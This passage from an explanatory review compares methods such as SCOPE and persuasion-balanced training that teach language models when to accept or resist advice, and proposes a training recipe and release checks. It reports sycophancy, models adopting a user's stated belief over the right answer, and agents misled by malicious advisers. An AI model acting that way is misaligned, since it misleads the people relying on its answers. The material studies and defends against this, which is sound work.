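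This result is unsurprising given the training data. For 94% of Qwen's training questions, the preferred response was the one the model had written with no context, and SCOPE rewarded that response in all four versions of the question. A model that ignored all context would therefore do very well on these questions. Sun and colleagues argue that the pairs with correct context penalise a model for distrusting everything. Those pairs do penalise a model that avoids suggested answers, as Llama did, but not one that ignores suggestions and answers on its own. The model gets little practice in noticing when its own answer is wrong and a suggestion is right.

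Llama had more such practice, because it may have been unable to answer up to 38% of its training questions correctly on its own. Even for those questions, the preferred response came from a prompt with a private note, so it did not show the model how to check a suggestion and then accept it.

Tests on Qwen with parts of the method removed also give only modest support for the four-way balance. Without the correct-context pairs, accuracy with correct context was 96.6% instead of 98.1%, and the misled rate was slightly lower, at 15.7%. Replacing the matched pairs with unmatched and random ones did more harm, raising the misled rate to 23.6%. The case for balance rests mainly on Llama's drop to 56.4%, which comes from a single training run. That run had as many training steps as SCOPE and so included about four times as many misleading prompts, which could explain part of the drop.

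The resistance to wrong suggestions that models learned from SCOPE also did not clearly extend to a new kind of adviser. On 300 questions from a separate test of sycophancy, Qwen's answers followed the user's stated belief 18.0% of the time both before and after training, and Llama's went from 14.3% to 14.0%. Llama's accuracy on maths problems with irrelevant details rose from 80.7% to 90.7%, but training on misleading prompts alone raised it to 90.0%.

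On MIST, the misled rate fell for every type of source. When the wrong answer appeared in an answer key, Qwen's rate fell from 60.9% to 30.4%. This is an improvement within MIST, where an answer key is wrong as often as it is right. But most real answer keys are correct, and a model that gave them no extra weight on questions it could not check would lose accuracy.

Both models are small, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues used one random seed throughout. Nobody has shown that SCOPE works on the most capable current models, which make fewer of the errors that SCOPE needs for its training data.

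### Training on both kinds of persuasion

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) comes closer to supplying what SCOPE lacks. Its method, persuasion-balanced training, covers attempts to talk a model out of both right and wrong answers. Models trained only to resist kept more of their right answers but largely lost the ability to accept corrections, while models trained only to accept had the opposite problem.

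Balanced training gave the best overall accuracy. It also gave the two Llama models in the study their highest scores on both kinds of persuasion, which suggests that they had become better at telling right arguments from wrong ones. If they had only become more or less willing to accept advice, one score would have improved at the expense of the other.

The training data came from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but it also improved Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Developers may therefore be able to use small models to produce training data for larger ones. The study also had the 70-billion-parameter model discuss questions with a weaker model. The team's accuracy depended on which model spoke first, but with balanced training the team did well in either order.

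### Training a model to give the same answer

An older method targeted only sycophancy. According to Sun and colleagues, Wei and colleagues (2023) trained models on synthetic data in which the user's stated opinion was unrelated to the right answer. This teaches a model that users' opinions carry no information about the answer, but many real users know something about the question they are asking.

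James Chua and colleagues described a version of consistency training for language models in 2024. The model first answers a plain prompt, and is then trained to give the same response when the prompt also contains a biasing cue. Developers do not need to know the right answer, so they can produce large amounts of training data cheaply.

Consistency training suits cues that should never matter, such as the order of the options. It is less suitable for advice, because a model that always gave the same answer with or without advice could never be corrected. SCOPE's training data for Qwen come close to consistency training, with the important difference that SCOPE uses only correct responses.

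### Training on the best answer the evidence allows

SCOPE always rewards the true answer, which works well when the model can check a suggestion. When it can't, the true answer may be a poor guide to what the model should have done. In the earlier example, a judge who is 80% sure should switch when an adviser who is right 90% of the time disagrees, although the judge's own answer will still be right in 31% of such cases. If the model were trained on true answers, the target would be to keep its answer in those cases and switch in the rest, though nothing in the prompt distinguishes them. With an ideal observer's answers, it would always be to switch. With enough examples, a model could learn the same policy from true answers, but it would have to average out the noise first.

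Some evidence for this idea comes from a task without an adviser. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. After each round, the model sees which flight the user preferred and has to work out what the user cares about, such as price or departure time. One version of Gemma 2 9B was trained on the recommendations of a Bayesian calculation, and another on the user's true choices.

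The version trained on Bayesian recommendations later agreed with the calculation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the other version and about a third for the original model. This measure favours the Bayesian version, because that version was trained on the calculation's recommendations. The errors are more informative. When the Bayesian version disagreed with the calculation, it gave 17% of its probability to the flight that the calculation ranked last, compared with 26% for the other version. The Bayesian version's uncertainty also matched the calculation's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.30.

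Tsvilodub and colleagues did not test the similar problem of weighing an adviser's record against one's own confidence. Their task also had a known set of possible preferences, which made the ideal answer easy to calculate. With real advice, a developer has to estimate how reliable the adviser is and how often the model's own answers are right.

### A recipe for training data

These methods cover different parts of selective trust, so a developer could combine them. Nobody appears to have tested the combination below.

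The developer first has the model answer each question several times without advice. This separates the questions it reliably gets right from those it reliably gets wrong. The developer can then build pairs for each case.

| Model's answer alone | Advice | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the right answer and finds the error in the advice | Adopts the advice |
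| Right | Right or irrelevant | Gives the right answer | Gives a wrong answer |
| Wrong | Right | Checks the advice, finds that it holds and adopts it | Repeats the model's original error |
| Cannot be checked | Comes with the adviser's record | Gives the ideal observer's answer | Gives the opposite answer |

The third row gives the model practice that is scarce in SCOPE. The preferred response there needs to include a real check, such as a calculation or a passage that settles the question, because a response that only copied the suggestion would teach the model to copy. The first and third rows should contribute equal numbers of examples, so that the model can't do well by always keeping its first answer or always switching.

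Nothing else in the prompt should reveal whether the advice is right. If wrong suggestions were usually longer or came mostly from forum posts, the model could learn to rely on those clues instead of the content. Right and wrong suggestions in the first three rows therefore need the same range of sources, lengths and tones.

In the last row, by contrast, the source should matter. The prompt could state that the adviser was right on 45 of its last 50 questions, and about 90% of that adviser's suggestions in the training data should then be right. Advisers' records should range from no better than chance to nearly perfect. If half of all suggestions in training are wrong and the prompts never mention reliability, the model may learn to treat every suggestion as equally likely to be right or wrong. When an adviser is right 90% of the time, the odds that a suggestion is right are 9 to 1 before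 any checking, so a model that starts from even odds will reject too many suggestions.

The ideal observer's answer also depends on how confident the model should be in its own answer. A model's stated confidence is often too high, so the developer should first adjust it to match how often the model is right, as Kumaran and colleagues did.

Students who had practised on an aid's missed alarms were no better at spotting its wrong diagnoses, and a model may generalise just as narrowly. The training data should therefore include true passages that do not apply, invented evidence, bare assertions and errors that other models made naturally, as well as planted mistakes.

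### Checks before release

A developer should test the trained model and the original on the same questions and compare their misled rates and correction rates. The developer should also calculate d′ and c to check that the trained model has not just become more reluctant to accept advice.

Measuring the correction rate requires harder questions than MIST offers. After SCOPE, Qwen got only 50 of the 1,000 questions wrong without context. A correction rate of 62% based on 50 answers has a margin of error of about 13 points, so a serious decline could go unnoticed. The test should include several hundred questions that the model reliably gets wrong without context.

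Some types of source should appear only in the test. Sun and colleagues kept their training and test questions separate but wrote the contexts for both in the same style. Their sycophancy results show that a large improvement on familiar material can disappear when the advice takes another form. A developer might leave all lecture notes and colleagues' emails out of training, then check whether the model handles them as well as it handles the sources it was trained on.

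The share of wrong advice should also vary, as it should in a fair comparison with people, and the adviser's record should be stated in some cases and left out in others. A model that has learned to use the record should accept more advice when the adviser is good. If it accepts the same amount either way, it has probably learned a fixed level of suspicion that suits only one kind of adviser.

Several training runs with different random seeds are necessary to show that an improvement is not luck. The trained model should also do better than the original model with an added procedure that needs no training, such as a warning in the prompt. Robinson and colleagues tested a more elaborate procedure of this kind. Their system chose an action without seeing the advice, rated the adviser's recommended action in a separate session, and then used Bayes' rule to update its trust in the adviser.

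This procedure raised agents' success rate with a malicious adviser from about 31% to 67%, but lowered it with a helpful one from about 91% to 74%. If the two kinds of adviser were equally common, the average would be about 70%, almost the same as with no adviser. Training would be more useful than this procedure if it kept most of the protection against malicious advisers and lost less of the benefit from helpful ones.

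Whether to release the model should depend on a calculation set out beforehand, using the expected share of wrong advice and how much harm each kind of error does. If 10% of the context in some application is misleading, the version of Llama trained only on misleading prompts would be about 19 points less accurate than the original, based on the MIST figures, although its misled rate is lower. SCOPE would be about 2 points more accurate than the original.

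These checks need repeating whenever the model changes. Unlike people, who may forget their training, a model retains its effects between uses, but later training can undo them. Preference training that rewards agreement with the user is an obvious risk, and a developer who tests the model only once would miss the effect.
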